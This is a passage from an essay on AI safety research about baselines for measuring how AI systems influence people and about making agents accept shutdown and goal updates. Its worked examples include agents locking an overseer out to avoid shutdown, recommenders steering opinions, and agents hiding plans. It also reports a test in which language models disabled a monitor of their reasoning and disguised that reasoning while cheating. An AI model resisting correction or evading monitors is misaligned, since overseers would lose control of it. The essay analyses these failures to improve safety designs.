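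Only 5% of students said they would prefer to live in a world without map apps, which counts against the explanation that they simply like switching off technology. A more serious concern is that students didn't expect the joint deactivation to happen. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, explains that it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants put the chance for Instagram at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt probably made the measured effect smaller.

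Users' answers also depend on the size of the imagined change. About 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on having it on campus for the next four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% placed a negative value on the four weeks and 57% preferred a world without it. The questions differ in form as well as scope, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a student can want everyone on campus to go without TikTok for a month and also prefer a world in which it exists.

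The answers also come from people who already live with the platforms. A TikTok user who imagines her campus without TikTok does so with tastes and friendships that TikTok has helped to shape. Other people's use evidently affects students who didn't use TikTok too, since 83% of them would pay something to have everyone else leave. A chatbot's designer who looked to non-users for a baseline would face the same problem, because someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have a boss, a teacher and a spouse who use one every day.

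### Losing a chatbot and never having had one

Randomised trials come closer to showing what people would do without an AI assistant than asking them to imagine it, because the trials assign access at random. Several recent trials have given one group an assistant, then taken it away and compared that group with people who worked without it.

The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports on experiments by American and British researchers in which some participants had an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes, in one case while solving fraction problems. Once the assistant was gone, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone from the start. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found a similar pattern among school students. Unlimited access to a chatbot helped them solve practice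 problems, but they scored lower than their peers on exams taken without it.

In another trial, *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, some students studied with ChatGPT and others used traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group remembered less, according to Dolan (2026) in *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory*.

The results are mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. The students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests that everyone took unaided, and the advantage was still there a week later.

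At the final test in each trial, nobody has the assistant, but one group has lost it and the other never had it for that task. The difference between the groups is the error a designer would make by removing the assistant only at the test, the same timing problem as in the Alice example. Compared with a person "without it from the start", a person "without the assistant from now on" is less persistent after ten minutes of fractions but better informed after a session in Contractor and Reyes's study. A designer therefore can't apply one standard correction to turn the "from now on" baseline into the "from the start" baseline.

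The alternative to the assistant also varied between trials. It was working alone in one and traditional study in another. A student with a good textbook and one with a blank page are both "without AI", but they may not learn equally well.

None of the control groups represents a world where nobody built the assistant. Their members went without it only for a session or a period of study. Contractor and Reyes note that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week and that people of college age are the most active group, so many of the students who worked "without AI" had presumably used it before. Their teachers may have used it to prepare lessons. To create a baseline without the assistant, researchers would have had to choose whole communities at random years ago and keep chatbots out of them ever since.

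The trials also measured knowledge, skill and persistence, while an agent that takes its goal from the baseline needs to know what people would have *wanted*. Researchers could estimate the average effect on people's wishes by randomising access to a chatbot for a year and then asking both groups about, for example, their career plans. But if a fifth more of the chatbot group wanted to study law, the trial wouldn't identify which of them would otherwise have chosen something else, so each person's own assistant would still have to guess.

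### A human tutor as the reference

Since inaction is so hard to define for a feed or a chatbot, a designer could choose some other reference openly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping people's preferences and that designers should set limits on how they do it. One of their limits, *bounded influence*, compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

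$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The gap may not exceed $\delta_{\max}$ at any step, and the gaps over the whole period may not add up to more than a budget $B$. This is looser than constrained real-time reward, which allows no difference at all and so tends to leave the system with nothing to do.

Kanwal and Tran write that culture and a person's stage of development affect which reference is appropriate. In some settings it may be minimal intervention. In education, they suggest it may be a human tutor.

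The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent's influence is within the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a girl's interest in mathematics is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there without help. A human tutor would raise it to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 over three months, and an AI tutor would raise it to 0.52, 0.65 and 0.75. If the limit is 0.5, the AI tutor exceeds it when the baseline is no help, because its influence adds up to $0.12+0.25+0.35=0.72$. When the baseline is the human tutor, the total is $0.02+0.05+0.05=0.12$, which is within the limit.

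An AI tutor that leaves her interest at 0.40 has no influence if the baseline is no help. If the baseline is the human tutor, its total influence is $0.10+0.20+0.30=0.60$, so the rule forbids it for failing to change her interest. Her parents may want a tutor to change her interest, but a rule meant to limit influence now requires it.

Culture also complicates the reference. In some families a 17-year-old chooses a career mostly alone, and in others parents and grandparents expect to steer the choice. A careers chatbot that gave firm advice might stay close to the reference in the second kind of family and far exceed it in the first. If the designer uses a single reference for everyone, the chatbot will treat one family's habits as the norm from which the other's deviate.

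The formula also has a technical weakness, because it compares averages. If designers apply it to a whole population, a feed that moves half its users up by 0.3 and the other half down by 0.3 produces no gap. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares entire distributions. Checking the limit person by person would also help, but that requires individual estimates, which are poor when made from recorded data.

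Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of $\pi_0$ open and say it reflects both empirical assumptions and moral commitments. They also concede that comparing a system with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences are linked to serious harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. A gambler left alone may keep wanting to gamble. Measured against that reference, a chatbot that helps him stop uses up its budget, and one that chats about football while he places his bets uses none. If the reference is instead that he sees an addiction counsellor, the first chatbot has little influence and the second has a great deal. But he may never have been able to afford a counsellor, in which case the second reference doesn't describe his life without the chatbot, and the designer would be choosing it because it is better for the gambler.

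## Holding the person's opinions or desires fixed

A held-fixed baseline leaves the agent in the world and fixes one thing about the person, such as the opinions she held before the agent showed her anything. Her real opinions keep changing, and the fixed ones are used only to calculate the agent's reward. This takes less imagination than comparing the gambler's chatbot with a counsellor, which requires the designer to imagine a different life for the gambler.

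### Clicks from the original opinions

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, analyse a system that chooses social media posts and earns reward for clicks. They draw it as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and which marks the agent's decision and its reward. One chain of arrows causes the trouble:

$$\text{posts shown}\to\text{influenced opinions}\to\text{clicks}.$$

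An emotional user's clicks, for instance, may be easier to predict, so the system can get more clicks by making her emotional.

Carey and colleagues say that an agent has a *control incentive* over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$E[U_{X_d}]\neq E[U].$$

Here $U$ is the agent's reward under the optimal policy, and $U_{X_d}$ is what the reward would be if $X$ alone took the value that $d$ would have given it. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. For example, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online would get better test results if no student fell ill, but she has no incentive to control illness because her decision doesn't affect it.

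Designers can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, so Carey and colleagues remove the arrow from the changed opinions to the reward. They do this by rewarding the system for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.

Koen Holtman, who moved the oracle's erasure into its planning, gave an example in an online discussion of this design. A system lines up five posts, and the user leaves as soon as one doesn't interest her. She clicks on a post about cats half the time. She clicks on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but if she does, it changes her opinion of pandas and she clicks on every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are:

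| Five posts about | With her opinions changing | By her original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises actual clicks shows the user pandas, while one that goes by her original opinions shows her cats, because its objective doesn't count clicks gained by changing her opinions.

Now suppose she had started with a 60% chance of clicking on the first panda post. The second system would show her pandas too, and her opinion would change as much as if the system had been designed to change it. Removing the incentive to influence someone doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. Holtman made the same point about a system whose available posts all change people's opinions. It will influence the user no matter how it chooses which posts to show.

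The design also needs a prediction of clicks that doesn't already include the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns by showing each user a single post. Holtman replied that posts are not independent in practice, and that one post per user would leave very little training data. Real systems pool the clicks of many users over long periods, which makes it hard to separate a user's original opinions from her later ones.

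### The sword and the mace

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman described a worse way this design can fail. In their example, a mobile game's software matches a newcomer with a skilled opponent carrying an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To stop this, a designer rewards the software for the purchases it would predict if the player still ranked the weapons as she did before the match.

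This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that handles exactly like the cheap one. The newcomer learns the same thing about fighting from either opponent, so the only difference between the two matches is in her ranking, which the calculation resets.

If the expensive weapon is a mace, she also starts learning how to fight with a mace. With invented prices, the software's records look like this:

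| Case | What she learns to use | How she ranks the mace | What she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a sword | Sword | Equal to the sword | $5 |
| Opponent has a mace | Mace | Above the sword | $20 |
| The case that sets the reward | Mace | Equal to the sword | Never observed |

Spending could depend on ranking or on skill, and both rules fit the first two rows perfectly. If it depends on ranking, a player in the third row spends $5, and the software gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the mace. If it depends on skill, she spends $20, and the software keeps promoting maces as if its reward had not changed, because skill now serves as a proxy for the opinion that the designer fixed.

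More data may not help much, because players who have learned to use a mace without coming to overrate it are probably unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace because she likes how it looks. The software would then choose everyone's opponents based on her taste.

Carey and colleagues had warned about such "proxies" in their paper. One of them, discussing Armstrong and Gorman's example, agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from influence, and said they had renamed the concept an *instrumental control incentive* to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The new name is accurate, but changing the name doesn't protect the player.

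Holtman thought the example's diagram was at fault. It left out other ways an opponent affects the player's spending (if an opponent steals all her possessions, she buys replacements), and it didn't show that what she learns about the game affects her ranking. A designer who adds these arrows can hold the player's knowledge fixed as well as her ranking, which closes the loophole. The designer could go on to fix other variables, but each one makes the software worse at selling anything, and Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be easier.

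This repairs the example because somebody had noticed that knowledge mattered and could measure it. The phrase "her original ranking, everything else being equal" has no definite meaning until the designer lists the other factors and decides which of them stay as the agent left them.

### An ice cream and a person on the path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, generalizes the repair to the recommender. It first divides the world into ordinary and *delicate* parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate influence can easily damage it, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent may use the ordinary parts as means to its ends but should have no incentive to use the delicate ones.

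The method supposes a situation that combines two courses of events. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with the lecturer. Putting the lecture online affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, they ask how students would do if the lecture were *not* online but attendance were the same as if it were online. In this situation, students stay at home as though they could watch a recording that doesn't exist.

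Farquhar and his coauthors apply the same device to an agent's reward. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\pi$ the policy the agent will follow afterwards, $Z$ the delicate part and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

its total reward if it takes $a$ and the ordinary parts respond, while $Z$ develops as it would have done after $\bar a$. This doesn't tell the agent to keep $Z$ constant, or to minimise its effect on $Z$. It only stops any effect on $Z$ from counting in the agent's favour (or against it).

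The first example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is held fixed at "on the path", the short way is worth nothing even after a push, so the agent goes the long way.

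They then gave the agent a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way, because the calculation now fixes the person's position at "in the river". Farquhar and his coauthors consider this sensible in many cases, since the harm has already happened, but it is less reassuring for opinions. A recommender that accidentally radicalised someone would then hold the radical opinions fixed and cater to them.

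They offer three sources for the fixed value:

| Source | What the calculation assumes about $Z$ |
|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It develops as it would under a trusted default policy |
| State baseline | It follows a rule for how the designer thinks it normally changes |
| Fixed state | It stays at a recorded value |

They call the first the most principled, so a "held-fixed" baseline may still contain a default policy. They classify the diamond-collecting robot's counterfactual reward function as a case of this kind. The robot's reward program is the delicate part, and its value comes from the policy of walking to the user. Their general scheme also restarts the forecast from the current state at every decision. It therefore has the same weakness as the stepwise baseline, because influence that has already happened becomes part of the starting point.

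The choice of default matters here as much as it did for the toy robots. Farquhar and his coauthors don't test a bad default, but we can work out the result from their payoffs. If the default policy were to push people, the agent would plan as though the person would be in the river next turn whatever it did. It would then value pushing and waiting at 10 each, and the long way at 1. An agent that chose to push would get its ice cream, while one that chose to wait would stand in front of the person indefinitely, expecting the path to clear.

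Their second experiment uses the simulated recommender whose default is to pick articles at random. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users visit more often. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a company may earn loyalty by good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. All three sources of the fixed value slowed the drift in preferences, with no real loss of accuracy and little effect on loyalty. The random-policy baseline did slightly better than the others.

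None of them stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and in this simulation that is enough to change them. Farquhar and his coauthors therefore say that their method ensures safety only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare stability to a puzzle box that opens at once if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already meet influences from many directions, but note that this would fail if the content a person finds most interesting happens to radicalise them.

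A designer could add a separate limit on side effects, such as the budget for influence that Kanwal and Tran propose. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices a person would make in one fixed decision context. Such a limit restricts influence whatever the agent's reason for it, but it needs its own reference policy.

Another way to cut the path uses no imagined values. *MONA* (2025) describes an agent that learns only from its immediate reward and from approval of its current step. By the same graphical test, it has no control incentive over any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. The objective doesn't include the user's later opinions, so nobody has to specify what they would have been. The agent still has a control incentive over the approval, so it may gain by swaying whoever gives it.

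### People who want shutdown for no reason

Opinions about posts are one candidate for fixing. Another is the wish to switch the agent off. *Stop button*, an online post from 2021, proposes this as an alternative to intervening on the button itself. Let $B$ mean that the button goes down and the agent shuts off soon afterwards, and let $V$ be whatever goal the agent had originally. The agent maximises

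$$U=B_s+V_f,$$

where $s$ marks the supposition that a human tries to press the button and $f$ the supposition that no human does. In training, the designer runs the agent through simulated episodes in which a modified model of human behaviour makes people want shutdown, and others in which it makes sure that they don't.

Ruth's agent would gain nothing by persuading her either way, since the calculation sets what she wants. It would lose by locking her out, because she has to be able to reach the button in the $s$ episodes. It wouldn't press the button unprompted, because that would spoil $V_f$. The author thinks the agent might watch people closely for signs that they want the button pressed, and then press it for them.

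The post acknowledges gaps in this approach. If the agent shuts down but its drones go on to kill everyone, both terms still score well. In another case, aliens alter people's brains until they want the button pressed, and the agent obliges because it has no reason to check where a wish came from. The post also leaves open which people count. Read literally, the condition that "no human" tries to press the button requires all of humanity to consent before the agent may work.

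Nate Soares, lead author on *Corrigibility*, replied that people's desires never respond to the agent in training, whereas Ruth wants the real agent off because of something it did. The agent's goal covers only people whom an intervention has made to want shutdown or not to want it, and no intervention set Ruth's desires. Soares argued that a capable agent would notice that its actions now affect what she wants and conclude that it had left training. The behaviour it learned there would then be a poor guide to what it does next. It might lock the doors and wait for the interventions to resume.

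The author answered that the agent has no special way to detect interventions. In training, the agent's policy runs first and gives people many reasons to object, and only afterwards does the designer make them want shutdown. The agent is therefore penalised for building a lockable lair even when people have good reasons to object, because supposing that they want to press the button changes nothing if they already do.

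Soares then pointed out that an agent unsure which kind of episode it is in has a reason to find out. If people's desires respond normally for part of an episode, the agent can frighten them and see whether they reach for the button. The author accepted that he had explained the timing badly, and his remedy was to fix people's desires for the whole episode, so that frightening them reveals nothing. But this strengthens the original objection, because the more completely the designer fixes people's desires in training, the less training resembles the world the agent will work in.

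Soares eventually restated the idea in a form that he couldn't immediately break. The agent acts as though a hidden random process, which it can't affect, determines how much people want it shut down, so it sees no benefit in manipulating them. He thought this worthwhile but uncomfortable, since the agent acts on a falsehood. He also noticed that the agent would accept bad bets, as Taylor's agent with the three-sided die did. For example, it would bet that it can do something alarming without making anyone want to shut it down.

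A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, concedes much of the argument, using the example of an agent that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designer secretly picks a dish, makes people say at random moments that they want it, and rewards the agent if they get it. The agent learns to treat what people say as evidence of the secret dish. At a real meetup, people object to the meat just after the agent suggests it. Suppose that such timing would arise by chance one time in twenty. The chance of five such objections in a row would be one in 3.2 million, so the agent would do better to conclude that people are reacting to it. But then their words are no longer evidence of a dish chosen in advance, and the agent loses its only reason to respect them.

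The author still defends the method for a stop button, where a single bit of information is enough and the agent shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, before it has seen much evidence that people react to it. This seems too optimistic. People frown, argue and ask questions long before they reach for a button, and an agent that predicts people well enough to be useful would probably know from the start that they respond to what it does. The author may be right that a neural network could learn an exception for this one subject, but neither of them tested it, so the question is open for the stop button. Both agree that the method fails as it stands for continuous instructions.

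The author later tried to bring training closer to reality by separating cases where people actually want shutdown from cases where they don't, and asking in each whether they could still control the agent. This brings back conditioning and some of its strangeness. If the agent publicly seizes the button and starts mass-producing paperclips, most cases where nobody wants it stopped may be ones where a black hole has swallowed the Earth. The agent would avoid seizing the button because doing so leads to bad cases of that kind, and the author did not consider this sane reasoning.

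### A person assembled from two dates

Holding someone's opinions or desires fixed also makes the agent serve a person who never existed. Suppose that in January Alice wanted 20% of her savings in shares, probably in part because she had a mortgage. She paid it off in June, and by December she has changed her mind about shares. If her assistant must invest her December bonus according to her original opinion, it acts for someone with January's opinion and December's finances, a combination Alice never had.

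The designer could fix something more fundamental, such as how Alice weighs risk against return, and let her beliefs about her finances change as her circumstances do. That would make the adviser more sensible, but it requires separating her values from her beliefs, and a year of advice will have affected both.

A policy baseline combines parts of two different histories. In the simulated recommender, it pairs the tastes a user would have developed under a random feed with the loyalty she developed because the real feed suited her. She keeps coming back for articles that, with those tastes, she might never have cared about. No experiment can produce this user, because nobody can see one feed and develop tastes under another. *Path-Specific Objectives* acknowledges that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify the quantity its agents maximise. A simulation can compute it, but only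 with further assumptions about how the two histories are linked.

The stop-button design replaces Ruth with two hypothetical people whose desires are held fixed. One wants the agent off for no reason, and the other doesn't press the button even while the agent wrecks the office. Ruth's actual wish depends on what the agent does, which is why she was given a button.

The longer the designer holds a user's opinions or desires fixed, the more this matters. Over an afternoon of posts about cats, her opinions barely change, so the recommender loses little by using the ones she had that morning. After ten years, she may have had children, changed jobs and learned that a newspaper she used to trust had invented its stories. A feed that still relied on her original opinions would keep recommending that newspaper.

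## An agent given the option of refusing an update

Most of the baselines so far are worlds that a designer has to imagine, and a few are rare events such as a blocked start signal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the baseline something the agent can do, by giving it a working option to refuse changes to its goal. The agent's reward for each action is its own prediction of how things would go if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting.

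The design aims for a *corrigible* goal, one that gives the agent no reason to avoid correction. An *update* is a change of goal made through a channel the designers have designated, and shutdown counts as an update to the goal of shutting down immediately. Hudson's forum post *defining corrigible and useful goals* compares letting the agent refuse an update to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

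### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Suppose Ruth's agent is cataloguing the archive again. A day's work is worth 10 under its present goal, and there is a 20% chance that Ruth will switch it to watering plants before it has done anything useful. Locking her out would reduce the day's work by 1. As with the simplest shutdown button, the agent expects 8 if it leaves Ruth able to switch it and 9 if it locks her out.

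Hudson changes the goal in stages. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward, under the original goal, that the agent expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as it can. In the first stage, the agent receives $Q(s,a)$ immediately as its reward and gives no weight to later rewards. This alone doesn't change its behaviour, because $Q$ already takes the future into account. Locking the door still scores higher than leaving it open, since the value of $Q$ for leaving it open includes the risk of an update.

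Every action then has two versions. In $a_0$ the agent refuses any update that arrives during the action, and in $a_1$ it accepts. Refusing loses the agent nothing, so an agent with the original goal would now leave the door open, refuse the update, and get 10. It no longer gains anything by giving up part of that to keep Ruth out.

The last step gives both versions the value predicted for refusing, and adds a bonus $\delta>0$ for accepting:

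$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\,[i=1],$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. With $\delta=0.1$, Ruth's agent faces these values:

| Action | By the original goal | By the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the door open and accept | 8 | 10.1 |
| Lock Ruth out and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Lock Ruth out and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

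The agent leaves the door open and accepts the update. It gets the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. Because the reward is a prediction, the trainer can give it after the agent has chosen an action but before it acts, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own beliefs or goal while acting.

The lottery that defeated utility indifference doesn't work here. Utility indifference considered only cases without a press, whereas Ruth's new agent supposes that it refuses a press. Refusing does nothing to the ticket, so the plan is worth 0.001. *defining corrigible and useful goals* draws the same contrast, noting that if a model conditions on not shutting down after somebody presses a button that reliably shuts it down, the remaining possibilities are very strange ("gods, aliens, simulations").

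### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the set of best actions in every situation would stay the same even when designated updates no longer changed the goal in some or all situations. The transformed goal passes this test because its reward depends only on the prediction for refusing, and whether an accepted update would have worked makes no difference to an agent that refuses.

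The main theorem covers every *basic* goal, meaning one that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The transformation makes any such goal corrigible. Until the first update signal arrives, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. This second part assumes the world treats the agent the same way whichever goal it has. Hudson expects that any departure from this would probably favour the corrigible agent, because people would cooperate with it more readily. A footnote adds that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers should ensure that it loses something by disrupting the channels.

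Thornley's earlier theorem, that agents often try to prevent or cause the button press, doesn't apply to Hudson's agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether anyone has manipulated its button. Hudson's agent breaks this assumption because it earns the bonus for choosing to accept, whatever follows.

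The definition also contains an imagined world in which Ruth sends an update and the state of the world records that it went through, but the agent keeps its old goal. If the agent really refuses, the state records a refusal instead, and Ruth might react very differently.

### Tiles, fruit and a monitor

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal square. Each tile shuts it down 90% of the time, but only one is a designated channel. The agent can disable a tile by pressing a button. It should disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times, and the table shows the results when both tiles were active.

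| Agent | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the option to refuse | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Ordinary, without the option | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed | 89% | 0% | 3% |

Since the tile works only 90% of the time, a shutdown rate of 89% is close to the maximum possible. Most of the agents without the option of refusing disabled the tile instead, which is the best evidence for giving agents that option. When the designated tile was off from the start, the transformed agent reached the goal every time.

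In a second experiment, an agent earns reward for picking fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that replaces its policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of episodes, while ordinary agents refused it in about 95%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 fruits under supervision per episode, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents.

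A later version of the paper adds a test of three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The researchers told the models to cheat and had a monitor read their reasoning. When the stated goal was to avoid getting caught, the models switched the monitor off in 87.5%, 32.8% and 100% of tasks. When the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it, these figures fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%. This mostly tests whether the models follow instructions, since the prompt describes the transformation and the models weren't trained on it. The more interesting result is that Kimi-K2.5 almost never tried to disguise its reasoning under the new prompt. It had done so in 42% of its cheating attempts when it had no way to disable the monitor. All three models still cheated, as expected, because the transformation doesn't improve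 the original goal.

### A refusal that alarms Ruth

Because refusing is a real action, the designer doesn't have to describe a world without the update. But the value of refusing still depends on what the option does and how people respond to it, and Ruth hasn't responded yet.

Suppose a refusal frightens her, and she cuts the power before the agent has done any work. Leaving the door open and refusing is then worth $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 0=8$. Locking her out is still worth 9, because no update arrives for the agent to refuse. With the bonus for accepting, the two plans score 8.1 and 9.1, so the transformed agent locks the door.

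The agent locks Ruth out to prevent a power cut that wouldn't have happened, because the real agent would have accepted her update and she would have left the power on. If she cuts the power after a fraction $r$ of refusals, leaving the door open is worth $10-2r$, and the agent locks her out whenever $r$ is above one half.

The theorem still holds in this case, since the definition of corrigibility covers only designated channels and the wall socket isn't one. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* accepts that the agent may resist other kinds of shutdown, and suggests that it will have less reason to if it expects people to try the designated channels first. That doesn't help here, because the prediction starts from a refusal, by which point Ruth has already tried the designated channel and it has failed.

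Several repairs are possible:

- **Add a dead man's switch.** The post proposes one that sends a shutdown signal if anything disrupts a channel. Ruth's agent would still lock the door, because it predicts what would happen if it refused that signal too. But then it would accept the signal and stop.
- **Designate the socket.** The agent must then be able to refuse a power cut, so it needs a battery that Ruth can't disconnect. This takes away its reason to lock her out, but it is a dangerous thing to give an agent if training fails to make it accept updates.
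- **Suppose that the refusal succeeds.** The post suggests this for refusals that might fail, and considers it safe because success is extremely likely. It restores the value of an open door to 10. But if a power cut counts as a failed refusal, the lottery returns. The agent can build a device that cuts its own power unless its ticket wins, and then a successful refusal implies a winning ticket.
- **Make refusals routine.** Training needs some real refusals anyway, to keep the predictions accurate. If Ruth knows that the agent refuses one update in a hundred at random, she will just send hers again. However, the prediction assumes that after refusing, the agent goes on acting by its original goal, so it refuses the next update as well. Five chance refusals in a row would happen once in ten billion times. Ruth would become alarmed well before that, and the training data would contain almost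 no examples of what she does next.

Another advantage of random refusals is that conditioning on a refusal gives the same prediction as intervening to cause one. If the agent refused mainly when a signal looked like a network fault, the records would show people staying calm after refusals, because nobody had sent anything. A prediction that conditions on refusal would then underestimate Ruth's alarm when the agent refuses a message she did send, whereas one that intervenes would estimate her reaction to that refusal.

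The design specifies *causal decision theory*, under which an agent considers only what its choice brings about. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* names this reliance as one of the two biggest theoretical limitations. A commenter objected that language models can reason in other ways, and that training shapes a whole policy rather than a single choice. An agent that reasoned non-causally might treat its own refusal as a sign that every copy was refusing, and predict that the company would recall them all. Hudson replied that training probably favours causal reasoning and that developers could train for it directly, but worried that this wouldn't be robust.

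Planning as if updates never take effect can cause problems even if nobody minds a refusal. Suppose Ruth announces that she will switch the agent to the plants tomorrow morning. It can catalogue the archive one box at a time, or spread it all over the floor, which is faster but still takes a week. An agent that will refuse the update should use the floor, so the transformed agent does too. In the morning it accepts the update and leaves the papers where they are. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't make shutdown harmless or keep people informed, and relies on the original goal for both.

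### A supposition for every shutdown time

Thornley's POST-agents have no option to refuse and no single no-shutdown baseline. A POST-agent, as before, compares only courses of events of the same length. If their shutdown times differ, it chooses between them at random, however much better one of them becomes. Real plans could usually end at any of several times. For these, Thornley proves from some further conditions that the agent maximises, in simplified notation,

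$$\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,E[u\mid\text{shutdown at time }\ell;\,a].$$

One of the possible "times" is never. Training fixes the weights $w_\ell$, and nothing the agent does changes them.

If shutdown comes at noon, Ruth's agent will have done 5 units of work if it left the door open, or 4 if it spent time locking it. If shutdown never comes, the figures are 10 and 9. The open door is better in both cases, so the agent leaves it open whatever the weights are and however likely Ruth is to press the button. It doesn't need a false belief to do this. It knows that a locked door would make shutdown less likely, but that doesn't affect its choice.

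Each term still conditions on a shutdown time, though, and Thornley admits that this allows the agent to *manage the news*. In his example, a coin toss leads to one of two situations. In the first, the agent runs until step 4 and ends with $2. In the second, people will probably shut it down at step 3 with $2, but if they don't, it runs until step 4 and ends with $5. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only in the second situation, which raises the overall chance of the $5 outcome from 10% to 40%. The agent builds the robot because the average among the cases where it lasts until step 4 rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while the cases that end at step 3 are worth $2 either way.

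Thornley thinks this will rarely matter, because the agent has to commit itself in advance and making a commitment takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, and with equal weights any price above about 42 cents would deter it. An agent that did go ahead would choose the cheapest method, which people would probably notice and could stop. He also expects most such commitments to be fairly benign, because the agent would mainly arrange to shut itself down unless it got very good news. In Ruth's lottery, for example, with equal weights on noon and never, the lottery plan scores 500 and cataloguing scores 7.5, so the agent chooses the lottery. It almost certainly loses and shuts itself down, which is safe but leaves Ruth without a catalogue.

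A commenter raised a related worry that an agent might hide a hostile plan, such as building an armed drone, to keep people from destroying the drone rather than to avoid being shut down. Thornley answered that anyone who saw the drone would probably shut down the agent too, in which case the agent would gain nothing by hiding it. His answer depends on a guess about how people would react, as does the value of a refusal in Hudson's design.

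Hudson objects that POST-agents can give great weight to what happens after very unlikely events, which could make them either less useful or incorrigible. The lottery example supports this objection. The two designs also share another fault, which Thornley illustrates with an agent that can work for $1 or steal $2. Working carries a 1% chance of early shutdown and stealing a 99% chance, and the agent earns another $100 if it is still running later. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a POST-agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Hudson's agent also steals if the shutdown would come through a designated channel, because it predicts $102 from stealing and refusing shutdown, and $101 from working and refusing. Both agents then let people shut them down. Thornley proposes retraining the agent so that it also cares about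 not stealing.

### Before, during and after an update

Until Ruth sends an update, Hudson's agent serves its original goal, including any mistakes in it. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is paperclips and which tries to take over the world. Somebody could stop it partway by saying "please stop", but only if they noticed in time.

The agent accepts the update because of the bonus and the channel, not because it shares Ruth's reasons. If Tom has her password, it accepts his update just as readily. The bonus gives the agent no reason to influence whether Ruth sends an update, but, like the agents that were indifferent to the button, the agent may still mislead her if that speeds up the cataloguing.

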